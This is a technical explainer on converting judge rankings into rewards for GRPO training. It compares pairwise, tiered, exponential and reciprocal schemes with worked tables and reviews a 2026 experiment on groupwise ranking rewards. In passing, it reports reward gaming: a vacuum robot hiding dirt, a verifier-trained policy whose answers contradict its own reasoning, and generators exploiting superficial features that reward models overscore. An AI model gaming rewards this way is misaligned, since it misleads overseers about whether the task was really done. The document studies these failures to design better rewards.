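# Does it matter how ranks are turned into rewards? Pairwise, exponential, tiered and reciprocal schemes in preference-based reinforcement learning

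## How a ranking of answers becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, a reward function scores the result, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Writing a good reward function is hard. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded when its camera detects no dirt, and may cover the dirt instead of removing it. Preference-based reinforcement learning, which two groups of researchers proposed independently in 2011, trains from judgments about which behaviour is better instead of a hand-written reward function. These judgments are relative, so they don't show how good either behaviour is.

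*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) treats reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as a wider category than preference-based reinforcement learning, because RLHF also includes numerical ratings, corrections and written comments. The survey notes, however, that researchers use the two names almost interchangeably. In recent language-model training, another language model often does the comparing, so the older name, preference-based reinforcement learning, fits better.

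A judge that ranks four answers from best to worst produces an order, but the algorithms that train language models require a number for each answer. Someone has to choose a rule for converting the order into numbers.

### One training step

The model being trained is called the policy because its relevant property here is the probability it gives each possible answer. In *Prioritizing the Best*, Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy to reason about images. A single step of their method works as follows.

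1. The policy produces eight complete answers to the same prompt, reasoning included. Each answer is a rollout, and the eight together are the group.
2. A verifier, which is an automatic check, compares each final answer with the known correct one and gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
3. A second language model, the judge, reads the rollouts that passed and sorts them into tiers, best first. Rollouts of equal quality share a tier.
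4. A formula turns each rollout's tier into a number and adds it to the pass-or-fail mark. The sum is the rollout's reward.
5. The algorithm converts the eight rewards into eight advantages. An advantage sets how strongly the update will raise or lower the probability of that rollout.
6. The update changes the policy's parameters accordingly, and the next step begins with fresh rollouts.

The judge is included because a rollout can pass the verifier despite bad reasoning. In one of their examples, the policy derives X = −11 and then gives 10 as its final answer, which happens to be correct. The verifier alone would reward that rollout as much as one with sound reasoning.

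Step 5 uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor, PPO, trained a second network of roughly the policy's own size to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's average instead. If the rewards in a group of G rollouts are r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

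where std is the standard deviation. This operation is standardisation. A rollout above the group's average gets a positive advantage and becomes more likely; one below it becomes less likely. If all the rewards are equal the formula gives 0/0, which by convention counts as zero, and the group teaches the policy nothing. That is the fate of any prompt on which all eight rollouts pass, unless something like a judge separates them.

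Two safeguards limit the update. Clipping compares a rollout's probability under the new policy with its probability under the policy that sampled it. Once that ratio has moved past a set margin in the rewarded direction, moving it further doesn't improve the objective. The KL penalty discourages the policy from drifting away from a fixed reference model, usually the one training started from, and measures the drift by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Neither safeguard depends on how the rewards were produced. The settings vary a good deal. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 rollouts per question and made only one update per round of sampling, so the old and new policies were identical when the update began and clipping had no effect.

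### Adding, multiplying, squaring

Standardisation discards some of the information in the rewards. Suppose three rollouts earn rewards of 1, 2 and 3.

| Change to the rewards | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 2, 3 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
| Add 10 to each | 11, 12, 13 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
| Multiply each by 5 | 5, 10, 15 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
| Square each | 1, 4, 9 | −1.11, −0.20, 1.31 |

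Adding a constant to every reward raises the mean by the same constant, so the subtraction removes it. Multiplying by a positive number scales the deviations and the standard deviation equally, so the division removes that too. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, which makes the second cancellation very slightly inexact.) Squaring preserves the order, since these rewards are all positive, but makes the gaps unequal. First place now leads second by 5 (9 against 4), while second leads third by only 3 (4 against 1). The middle rollout, which is pushed neither up nor down in the first three rows, is now pushed down.

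The choice of reward numbers can change the advantages only within limits, because the advantages in a group always average zero and their squares always average one. With three rollouts, this leaves one free quantity, the position of the middle rollout, which can range from −0.71 (level with the worst) to 0.71 (level with the best). With two rollouts, there are no free quantities. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, point out that the better of two always gets +1 and the worse −1, whatever the rewards were, so GRPO on pairs learns only from comparisons. A group of eight has six free quantities, and any effect from the choice of numbers has to come through those.

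A uniform change in the scale of rewards cancels out only when advantages are divided by the standard deviation, and not every variant of GRPO does this. Dr. GRPO removes the division to mitigate a bias, as *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports in its survey of the field. Without it, multiplying every reward by 5 makes every advantage five times as large. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) interprets the division as an adaptive step size. With pass-or-fail rewards and a success rate of 50%, the standard deviation is 0.5, so the division doubles the deviations. At a success rate of 90%, the standard deviation is 0.3, so the division more than triples them. The spread of rewards within a prompt therefore affects how its update compares with those of other prompts, even when a uniform change of scale cancels out.

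### Why order is more trustworthy than distance

One could object that a good judge should simply report how much better one answer is than another, and then no conversion would be needed. Reward models seem to offer this. A reward model is a network that gives each answer a numerical score, and developers usually train it on pairs of answers in which a person or a model has marked the better one. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, first published in 1952:

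$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

Here r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two answers. If the scores are equal, each answer is equally likely to win, and the larger the gap, the more likely the higher-scoring answer is to win. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt leaves the fit to the data unchanged, as Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) note in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*.

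Differences between scores in the Bradley-Terry formula are meaningful because they correspond to win rates, but in practice the data are too sparse to estimate them directly. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts the formula's use in reward modeling with its use in a public leaderboard, which had more than 1.7 million comparisons of 130 chatbots. A reward model is typically trained on only one comparison per answer, so it has to estimate how that answer compares with others from similarities between answers.

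The distances also depend on an assumption about noise. Bradley-Terry follows if the differences between annotators' errors have a logistic distribution. If the distribution is Gaussian instead, which Sun and colleagues also consider, the same win rates yield different gaps. For example, three answers might beat a reference answer 90%, 99% and 99.9% of the time. Both assumptions put them in the same order, but the two steps between them are nearly equal under the logistic assumption (2.40 and 2.31), while under the Gaussian assumption the second step is about a quarter smaller than the first.

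Sun and colleagues conclude that a reward model only needs to put answers in the right order. That is correct for picking the best of several finished answers, but I think an example from Wang and colleagues shows that it isn't enough for training. They consider two answers that beat a reference 99% and 99.9% of the time, and work out what the policy would converge to under a KL penalty of fixed strength. With raw Bradley-Terry scores, training multiplies the odds of the second answer relative to the first by about 10. With an order-preserving transformation that flattens high scores, the factor is 1.01. Their calculation doesn't standardise rewards within a group, so the figures don't carry over to GRPO. Still, it shows that two reward functions can rank answers identically and have very different optimal policies.

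### One at a time or all together

A judge can score each rollout alone (pointwise) or compare all the candidates for a prompt in one pass and rank them (groupwise). Jia and colleagues ran both methods with the same judge model. They prompted it for pointwise scores between 0 and 1 and described what 1.0, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.0 should mean. When they prompted it for groupwise ranks, they told it not to force an order where it found no clear difference in quality.

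*ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that as a policy improves, its rollouts become more alike and their pointwise scores crowd into a narrow band, such as 0.8 to 0.9. When the judge scored the same rollouts repeatedly, the random variation was about as large as the differences between rollouts. GRPO amplifies this noise when it standardises the scores. Scores of 0.84, 0.85 and 0.86 produce the same advantages as 1, 2 and 3, so a gap of 0.01 that may be pure noise drives a full-strength update.

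Ranking is meant to help because the judge applies one standard to all the candidates at once. To test this, Jia and colleagues took 500 prompts with eight rollouts each and repeated the judging four times. The average variance of a rollout's reward was 0.026 with pointwise judging and 0.016 with groupwise ranking. This is encouraging, but the comparison may favour ranking somewhat, because the ranking reward is fixed at zero whenever fewer than two rollouts pass, whereas a pointwise score can always vary. Ranking also does not prevent the amplification by itself. If a judge puts three equally good answers in an arbitrary order, standardisation magnifies those false differences too, so it is important to allow ties.

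### Order, shape and scale

A judge ranks the answers, possibly with ties. A rank-to-reward mapping turns each rank into a number, and never gives a lower-ranked answer a larger reward than a higher-ranked one. Infinitely many mappings meet this condition. Whether it matters which one a developer uses depends on how the mappings differ, and discussions of the subject easily confuse three kinds of difference.

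One choice is whether to use only the order of the answers. A developer who already has numerical scores can keep them or replace them with ranks. Replacing them discards the distances between answers, which can help or hurt. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) favours keeping the scores. It considers several ways of reshaping them before GRPO, including one that substitutes ranks and one that boosts only the winner. It prefers applying a power function to the standardised scores, arguing that this preserves the order, retains information about magnitude and widens gaps that are already informative.

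Another is the shape of the mapping, meaning the relative sizes of the gaps between ranks. The top answer might earn far more than the rest, whose rewards are close together, or the rewards might be evenly spaced. Squaring the rewards in the table above changed only the shape. Jia and colleagues compared four shapes and found that the choice made little difference. A developer can also compute the reward directly from comparisons. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) averages how strongly a preference model favours each rollout over the others in its group. In the simplest case, with one dimension of preference, the method reduces to GRPO with that average as the reward.

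The last is a reward's scale relative to other rewards. Standardisation cancels any rescaling of the total reward, but not a rescaling of just one component. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) proved in *MO-GRPO* that when several uncorrelated rewards are summed before standardising, each one's correlation with the advantage equals its own standard deviation divided by that of the sum (in the limit of large groups). Two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5 therefore correlate with the advantage at about 0.20 and 0.98, so the first has almost no influence on the policy.

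In one experiment, a small Llama model was trained with GRPO to translate English into Japanese, with rewards for both accuracy and readability. Its readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90, but its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60, and it eventually stopped writing Japanese characters at all. Standardising each reward separately before adding them prevented this. That gives the rewards equal influence, which developers don't always want. For example, a check for correctness should probably outweigh a judge's opinion of style.

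Mixed rewards are common enough for this to matter in practice. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 went through a final phase of GRPO that combined rule-based rewards for reasoning with preference rewards for helpfulness and safety. In Jia and colleagues' method, a correct rollout earns 1 and an incorrect one earns 0. The ranking adds or subtracts at most 0.5 from the reward for a correct rollout, so even the weakest correct rollout earns more than any incorrect one. If the ranking part were tripled, with its order and shape unchanged, the weakest correct rollout could fall to −0.5, and the update would then favour a wrong answer over a right one.

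## The four schemes worked through on the same rankings

Suppose a judge has sorted K candidates into M tiers, best first. Each candidate beats those in lower tiers, ties with the others in its own tier and loses to those in higher tiers. Jia and colleagues tried four rules for turning such a ranking into rewards. The four rules produce the same training signal on some rankings and considerably different signals on others.

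### The formulas

The pairwise win rate, their default, treats the ranking as the results of a round of matches. A candidate that beats b others and ties with c of them scores

$$s = \frac{b + \tfrac{1}{2}c}{K-1}$$

No matches actually take place. The judge ranks all the candidates in one pass, and the win rate is arithmetic on that ranking.

The tiered scheme gives a candidate in tier m

$$s = 1 - \frac{m-1}{M-1}$$

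The top tier gets 1, the bottom tier gets 0, and the steps between them are equal however many candidates each tier holds.

The reciprocal scheme starts from 1/r for rank r, then applies min-max normalisation, which stretches the scores so that the best is 1 and the worst is 0. If R is the lowest rank in use,

$$s = \frac{1/r - 1/R}{1 - 1/R}$$

The exponential scheme starts from a score that shrinks by a constant factor γ with each rank. With the same min-max normalisation it becomes

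$$s = \frac{\gamma^{\,r-1} - \gamma^{\,R-1}}{1 - \gamma^{\,R-1}}$$

Jia and colleagues give a formula only for the pairwise win rate and describe the alternatives in about a sentence each. They don't specify the value of γ, the kind of normalisation used in the exponential scheme, the end points of the tiered scheme, or whether the candidate after a two-way tie for second place has rank 3 or rank 4. The calculations in this section use γ = 1/2, scores from 1 to 0 throughout, and rank 3 for the candidate after such a tie. They are arithmetic on the definitions and involve no training runs.

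The last step is centring, in which Jia and colleagues subtract the average score of the ranked candidates from each score. The ranking therefore moves reward from weaker candidates to stronger ones without adding any overall. If all the candidates tie, every centred score is zero.

### Two rankings with ties

Jia and colleagues illustrate the pairwise win rate with four candidates ranked A > {B, C} > D. A beats all three opponents and scores 1. B beats D, ties with C and loses to A, so it gets 1.5 points out of 3 and scores 0.5. The table also shows the other schemes and a ranking in which the top three tie.

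| Scheme | A > {B, C} > D | {A, B, C} > D |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise win rate | 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.667, 0.667, 0.667, 0 |
| Tiered | 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| Exponential (γ = 1/2) | 1, 0.333, 0.333, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| Reciprocal | 1, 0.25, 0.25, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0 |

In the right-hand column, the pairwise win rate gives the leaders only 0.667, because each of them beats one opponent and draws with two. This scheme always averages 0.5. Each pair of candidates splits one point, either 1 and 0 or ½ and ½, so the points add up to the number of pairs, K(K−1)/2. Dividing by K−1 to get win rates, and then by K to average them, gives ½. Centring therefore always subtracts 0.5, and the centred score always lies between −0.5 and 0.5. The tiered scheme has no fixed average; it averages 0.5 in the left-hand column and 0.75 in the right-hand one.

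If the ranking is the only source of reward, the difference between 0.667 and 1 has no effect. When the rewards take just two values, standardisation gives the same advantages whatever those values are, here 0.58 for each of the leaders and −1.73 for D. The difference does matter when the rank score is added to a pass mark of 1, as in the method of Jia and colleagues. D then gets 0.5 under the pairwise win rate and 0.25 under the tiered scheme. With seven candidates tied at the top and one below them, the lowest gets 0.5 under the pairwise win rate and 0.125 under the tiered scheme. The tiered scheme therefore gives it almost as little reward as a rollout that failed, even though it passed the verifier.

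The pairwise and tiered schemes can differ after standardisation only if a ranking has at least three tiers of unequal size, as in a knockout tournament. Eight players yield one winner, one losing finalist, two losing semi-finalists and four first-round losers. The pairwise win rate gives the winner an advantage of 1.64 and each losing semi-finalist 0.47, while the tiered scheme gives them 2.02 and 0.12. The tiered scheme counts tiers instead of opponents, so a crowded bottom tier pulls the average down and leaves the winner further above it.

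### Eight candidates and no ties

Without ties, the candidate at rank r of K beats K − r others, so its pairwise win rate is (K − r)/(K − 1). The tiered scheme then has as many tiers as candidates and gives the same reward, 1 − (r − 1)/(K − 1). The four schemes therefore produce three reward shapes, and the one shared by the pairwise and tiered schemes can be called "linear".

| Rank | Linear: reward | Linear: advantage | Exponential: reward | Exponential: advantage | Reciprocal: reward | Reciprocal: advantage |
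|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.53 | 1.00 | 2.32 | 1.00 | 2.40 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 1.09 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.24 | −0.02 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.12 | −0.38 | 0.14 | −0.33 |
| 5 | 0.43 | −0.22 | 0.06 | −0.58 | 0.09 | −0.51 |
| 6 | 0.29 | −0.65 | 0.02 | −0.67 | 0.05 | −0.63 |
| 7 | 0.14 | −1.09 | 0.01 | −0.72 | 0.02 | −0.72 |
| 8 | 0.00 | −1.53 | 0.00 | −0.75 | 0.00 | −0.78 |

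The linear scheme makes the top four rollouts more likely and the bottom four less likely. Under the reciprocal scheme, only ranks 1 and 2 have a positive advantage. The third-best of eight is pushed down very slightly, and the fourth-best noticeably more. The reciprocal scheme also barely distinguishes the sixth-best rollout from the worst, while the linear scheme pushes the worst down more than twice as hard as the sixth. The squared advantages, which always sum to eight in a group of eight, show how concentrated each scheme is. Rank 1 accounts for 29% of that total under the linear scheme and 72% under the reciprocal one.

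The correlation between two sets of advantages measures how similar they are. A correlation of 1 means the two schemes produce identical updates.

| Candidates | Reciprocal against linear | Exponential (γ = 1/2) against linear |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 8 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| 64 | 0.54 | 0.37 |

The schemes can't differ with two candidates, but they diverge as the group grows. At eight candidates they are still fairly similar. At 64, the group size in *DeepSeekMath*, the reciprocal scheme gives the winner an advantage of 6.6, while the linear scheme gives it 1.7. An experiment with groups of eight, in which the judge ranks only the rollouts that passed, therefore can't show what would happen in much larger groups.

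The missing decay factor also matters. With eight candidates and γ = 1/2, the exponential and reciprocal schemes have a correlation of 0.997, so they are practically the same. With γ = 0.9, the exponential scheme is instead close to the linear one, with a correlation of 0.99. As γ approaches zero, the exponential scheme rewards only the winner, and its correlation with the linear scheme drops to 0.58. An exponential scheme can therefore be anything from almost linear to winner-takes-all, and its results are hard to interpret without the decay factor.

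*REATS* (2026), a method that uses a language model to combine time-series forecasts, compares reciprocal, exponential and linear rewards under GRPO, but as functions of a measured error instead of a rank. It favors the reciprocal form because that form separates near-perfect candidates sharply and stops one terrible forecast from inflating the standard deviation and shrinking the differences between the other forecasts' advantages. Only the first reason applies to rankings. A terrible answer is ranked last no matter how bad it is, so every rank-based scheme already protects against such outliers.

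### When the judge swaps two candidates

Separating the top ranks sharply is useful only if the judge orders them correctly. If it swaps the best and second-best of eight, each of the two receives a reward that is wrong by 0.14 under the linear scheme, 0.50 under the exponential scheme and 0.57 under the reciprocal scheme, which is four times the linear error. After standardisation, the errors in the advantages are 0.44 for the linear scheme and 1.82 for the reciprocal one.

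A swap at the bottom affects the linear scheme more than the reciprocal one. If the judge confuses ranks 7 and 8, the linear scheme is again wrong by 0.14, but the reciprocal scheme is wrong by only 0.02. When scores run from 1 to 0, the gaps between neighbouring ranks always add up to 1, so a scheme with larger gaps at the top must have smaller gaps elsewhere. A top-heavy scheme therefore has the same total sensitivity to neighbouring swaps as a linear one, but most of it falls on the comparison between ranks 1 and 2.

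*GRRM* (2026), which trains a ranking judge for machine translation, argues that any inversion in the ranking gives GRPO a misleading gradient. That is true, but the damage varies a lot. When ranks 1 and 2 are swapped, both answers keep a positive advantage under all the schemes here, so the policy still moves towards two good answers, but in the wrong proportions. A swap across the group's average reverses the sign of the advantage. Under the linear scheme, the average lies between ranks 4 and 5, and swapping those two makes the policy move away from an answer it should have moved towards, though only weakly (−0.22 instead of 0.22).

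In *Voting with the Graph*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a 32-billion-parameter judge on sets of one answer that people preferred and three that they rejected. With the prompt they used for most of their training, the judge chose wrongly in about one in seven comparisons, excluding those it called a tie. The two best rollouts from a single policy are probably closer in quality than a preferred and a rejected answer, so the error rate at the top of a group may well be higher.

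Even so, noise isn't a decisive argument against top-heavy schemes. If the judge gets the top pair wrong one time in seven, the average gap between their rewards shrinks to about 71% of its intended size under every scheme. The reciprocal scheme magnifies the six correct verdicts as much as the wrong one. The schemes differ in how much of each update depends on the verdict on the top pair, and so in how much updates vary from prompt to prompt.

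### Adding the rollouts that failed

Unlike the examples so far, the method of Jia and colleagues ranks only the candidates that pass, and failures get a reward of 0. Each pass gets 1 plus its centred rank score. If four candidates in a group of eight pass, with no ties, their rewards are 1.50, 1.17, 0.83 and 0.50 under the linear scheme, and 1.64, 0.97, 0.75 and 0.64 under the reciprocal scheme. The advantages over the whole group of eight are as follows.

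| Rollout | Linear | Exponential | Reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best pass | 1.77 | 1.95 | 2.00 |
| Second | 1.18 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Third | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Worst pass | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Each failure | −0.88 | −0.88 | −0.88 |

Centred scores add up to zero, so the average reward in the group equals the share of rollouts that passed, here 0.5. Under the linear scheme the worst pass also earns 0.5, so its advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from it, even though the answer was correct. Under the reciprocal scheme its advantage is small but positive. As the pass rate rises, so does the average reward, and the weakest correct rollout's advantage becomes negative. With six passes out of eight, it is −0.48 under the linear scheme and −0.08 under the reciprocal one.

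In the pure ranking, the reciprocal scheme was harsher on the middle of the group, since it pushed down six of the eight candidates. But here it penalises the weakest correct answer less than the other scheme does, because its average score is low and the last-placed candidate falls less far below it.

Standardisation no longer removes the scale of the rank score, because that score is now only one part of the reward. Halving the linear rank scores raises the worst pass's advantage from 0 to 0.48. The exponential scheme's unstated normalisation matters for the same reason. Dividing each score by the total, instead of stretching the scores to run from 1 to 0, leaves the four passes much closer together and raises the worst pass's advantage from 0.19 to 0.61. That is a far larger change than switching from the exponential to the reciprocal scheme makes.

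Including the failures also makes the schemes more alike. The correlation between linear and reciprocal advantages is 0.93 among the four passes alone. It rises to 0.98 over the full group of eight because both schemes treat the four failures the same way and put a large gap between passing and failing. Rank-to-reward mappings used on top of a pass-or-fail check are therefore likely to differ less than their formulas suggest.

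### One linear rule under several names

Published methods often present their conversion as a design choice of their own, but several of them are the same rule. ArenaRL, the method of Zhang and colleagues, numbers the ranks from 0 and gives the rollout at position p in a group of N

$$r = 1 - \frac{p}{N-1}$$

The listwise baseline of Liu and colleagues, in which a judge ranks all the answers at once, uses

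$$r = 1 - \frac{2p}{N-1}$$

The ArenaRL reward runs from 1 to 0 and the listwise reward from 1 to −1. Doubling the ArenaRL reward and subtracting 1 gives the listwise reward. Standardisation cancels both operations, so the two schemes give identical advantages. The pairwise win rate and the tiered scheme also give the same advantages when there are no ties.

Liu and colleagues' own method scores each answer by its wins minus its losses, and a tie counts as neither. This looks like a different treatment of ties from the half-point rule, but it isn't. If an answer has w wins, l losses and t ties against N − 1 opponents, then

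$$\frac{w+\tfrac{1}{2}t}{N-1} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{w-l}{N-1}\right)$$

Net wins are the pairwise win rate, shifted and rescaled. What is new in the method is an earlier step that removes contradictions from the judge's verdicts. A judge that compares answers two at a time can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Liu and colleagues found such cycles in 5 to 9% of sets of four answers, even with the strongest judges they tried. Their method discards the verdicts that conflict with the best overall order it can find before counting wins and losses.

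Because these papers all convert ranks to rewards in the same way, some of their comparisons change only how the ranking is produced. Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter travel-planning agent with five kinds of tournament, all followed by the linear formula, and measured how often its plans beat reference plans from strong commercial models. The agent won 16.4% of the time before this training. Comparing each rollout only with a single reference rollout, which takes seven comparisons for a group of eight, raised this to 27.8%. A full round robin, with 28 comparisons, reached 32.9%. A knockout seeded by a preliminary ranking reached 32.5% with 14 comparisons, while a double-elimination tournament with random seeding and the same number of comparisons reached 30.2%. With the formula fixed, a better ranking therefore raised the win rate by up to about five points.

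In the main experiment, ArenaRL won 41.8% of the time, compared with 16.4% for GRPO with pointwise scores. We can't confidently attribute this gap to ranking alone, because the ArenaRL judge also read the agent's reasoning and tool use, while the pointwise judge scored only the final answer.

Liu and colleagues made a similar comparison using a 14-billion-parameter model and GRPO. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the listwise baseline scored 49.4 and the pairwise win-rate baseline scored 51.6. The two conversions agree except where there are ties or cycles, so most of the difference is presumably because the judge is more accurate when it is given two answers at a time instead of the whole list.

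Their tables also show roughly how much such scores vary by chance. One of the methods they tested, HodgeRank, uses least squares to find the scores whose differences best fit the judge's verdicts. When the judge has compared every pair, each answer's score is its net wins divided by the size of the group, which is again the pairwise win rate on a different scale. HodgeRank nevertheless scored 52.5, against 51.6 for the win-rate baseline. Some of that gap might come from how the baseline counts ties, since the judge called about 8% of pairs a tie in a separate test. But the baseline scored 51.6 in the main comparison and 50.6 in a later one with the same model and judge prompt. A difference of about one point on this benchmark is probably noise, even though each figure averages five runs.

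### Whether to keep ties

Giving each side of a tie half a point is common beyond preference-based training. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by users' votes, counts a tie as one win and one loss, according to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025). Its maintainers have also suggested dropping ties. ArenaRL instead always produces a strict order. When two rollouts are eliminated in the same round, it ranks them by their average scores from earlier matches.

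Forcing an order on equal answers does limited harm if the order is random. Three equally good answers would get linear advantages of 1.22, 0 and −1.22 in random order, and these errors average out over many prompts, though they make the updates noisier. The errors don't average out if the judge consistently favors some feature when breaking ties. Zhang and colleagues mention a preference for length as a known weakness of such judges, and a judge that always ranked the longest of three equal answers first would train the policy to write longer answers. Allowing ties, as Jia and colleagues do, guards against this.

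Two of the judge prompts tested by Liu and colleagues contain the same criteria and differ mainly in how they handle uncertainty. One asks the judge to find a winner whenever possible, and the other tells it to declare a tie whenever it is unsure. The cautious prompt cut the share of answer sets with cycles from 5.7% to 2.3%, but it also lowered the judge's measured accuracy from 82.0% to 76.8%. Policies trained with the cautious prompt still scored higher on Arena-Hard under all three methods tested, although the gains of 1.0 to 1.4 points are close to the size of the noise.

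There is more evidence from models that learn from pairs of examples. The developer can leave ties out or include them in the Bradley-Terry loss with a target of 0.5 instead of 1 or 0, which pulls the two scores together. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) compared these options. Its system is a world model, which predicts how an environment will change after an action, so the preferences concern which of two predictions is more realistic. The comparison used three small puzzle environments, two ways of choosing which pairs to label, 10,000 labels and five runs per setting. In the box-pushing game Sokoban, including ties cut the error from 0.115 to 0.086 in one setting and raised it from 0.078 to 0.085 in another. Most of the differences across the study fell within the confidence intervals, and there was no pattern.

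In *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) found a much larger effect for reward models that score generated videos. Annotators marked each video as a pass or a fail. A pass paired with a fail counted as a win, and a pair of passes counted as a tie. The researchers trained one reward model on wins only and another on wins and ties, then used each to train the same video generator with a version of GRPO.

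| Reward model's training data | Accuracy of the reward model | Human fidelity of the generator's videos | Motion quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator before this training | – | 0.843 | −0.098 |
| Wins only | 77.6% | 0.869 | 0.172 |
| Wins and pass–pass ties | 78.3% | 0.900 | 0.330 |
| Wins, pass–pass ties and fail–fail ties | 77.8% | 0.870 | 0.069 |

Adding the pass–pass ties hardly changed the reward model's accuracy, but it more than doubled the generator's gain in human fidelity, a measure of whether people in the videos keep plausible bodies, clothes and identities. In Lian and colleagues' explanation, a loss that only separates passes from fails doesn't limit how far apart two good videos can score. The reward model can then give a few good videos extreme scores for some superficial feature, and GRPO turns those scores into large advantages that train the generator to produce that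 feature. Ties pull the good videos' scores together. The researchers observed smaller advantages for the top-ranked videos, which is the same kind of change as moving from a top-heavy mapping towards a flatter one.

The model trained with ties saw 500,000 pairs and the one without them 350,000, so some of the benefit could come from the extra data. The results also have no error bars, but a second reward-model design showed the same improvement in human fidelity, from 0.867 to 0.886, which makes a fluke less likely.

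The results may differ from RENEW's because SoliReward's ties added information that its other comparisons lacked. In RENEW, a tie meant that two predictions were exactly equally far from the truth, and the ordinary comparisons already conveyed how far each prediction was from the truth. In SoliReward, only the ties showed how the good videos compared with one another. A judge's ranking of correct rollouts seems closer to SoliReward in this respect, because the pass mark doesn't distinguish among them, but neither experiment tested that case.

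Not every pair with the same label is a tie. Two videos can both fail, one with a slightly odd hand and the other with a melting face. Lian and colleagues blame such false ties for the poor results in the last row of the table, but the model in that row also used a different loss, which treats a tie as a third possible outcome and may have contributed to those results. *Reward Lightning* (2026), also on video generation, uses a loss of this kind and reports that it keeps the scores of tied pairs close together, whereas the plain Bradley-Terry loss often leaves sizeable gaps between them. Its ties come from direct comparisons of two videos, so they are more likely to be real. Lian and colleagues suggest not counting a pair as a tie if two items with the same "pass" label could still differ noticeably in quality, as when "pass" only means good enough.

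## The 2026 experiment that compared the four schemes

Jia and colleagues tested the four schemes in April 2026. Their paper was mainly about how a policy that learns only from a verifier can give correct final answers that its own reasoning contradicts. When they trained a policy with the verifier alone, the share of its answers that didn't match the reasoning rose from 6% at step 60 to 19% at step 140.

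On multiple-choice questions, the policy's reasoning typically led to one option, but its final answer was the letter of another. On open questions, it tended to derive one result and then state a different one without any new derivation. A smaller policy, with 3 billion parameters, started out worse and drifted in the same way.

The proposed remedy, Groupwise Ranking Reward, has a judge rank the rollouts that pass and adds a centred rank score to each one's reward for passing. The four schemes are different ways of computing that score.

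### The training runs and the test

Every run in the main comparison started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model that accepts images and text. Jia and colleagues trained it with GRPO in groups of eight, for two epochs (two passes through the data), on a collection of image-based reasoning problems called ViRL. The runs differed only in the reward:

- The baseline used the verifier alone.
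- One run added the score of a process reward model, a network that marks each step of the reasoning as true or false. The score is the share of steps it marks as true.
- One added a pointwise score between 0 and 1 from a judge, the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b.
- One added the centred rank score, with the same model as judge and the pairwise win rate as the mapping.

The added score always had the same weight as the verifier's mark. The judge received only text, not the image. Groupwise ranking also needs fewer calls to the judge, one per prompt instead of the one per rollout that pointwise judging needs.

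The test used 500 questions drawn at random from each of five benchmarks. MathVision, MathVista and WeMath cover mathematics with images, while MMMU and MMMU-Pro cover a broader range of subjects. About four in five of the 2,500 questions were multiple-choice.

Ordinary accuracy can't detect the problem they set out to fix, so their main measure is reliability-conditioned accuracy:

$$\text{reliability-conditioned accuracy} = \text{accuracy} - \text{share of answers that are correct but inconsistent}$$

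To find the inconsistent answers, a judge model extracts the final answer and the conclusion that the reasoning supports, then checks whether they agree, ignoring trivial differences such as a missing unit. The judge makes some mistakes. If the answer options appear only in the image, it may wrongly report a mismatch between reasoning about a shape and a final answer of "C". It can also miss a late change in the policy's conclusion if the policy explained it too briefly.

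The measure is narrower than its name suggests because it requires the reasoning to agree with the answer but not to be valid. A poor argument that leads consistently to the right answer counts in full.

### Main results

| Training reward | Accuracy (%) | Correct but inconsistent (%) | Reliability-conditioned accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 49.0 | 1.7 | 47.3 |
| Verifier only | 53.6 | 6.2 | 47.4 |
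| Verifier and process reward model | 49.1 | 2.3 | 46.8 |
| Verifier and pointwise judging | 53.8 | 1.5 | 52.3 |
| Verifier and groupwise ranking | 55.9 | 1.2 | 54.7 |

Training with the verifier alone raised accuracy by 4.6 points, but inconsistent answers offset nearly all of the gain. The process reward model kept inconsistency low but barely raised accuracy. Jia and colleagues suspect that the policy's reasoning had become too different from the text used to train that model to mark steps.

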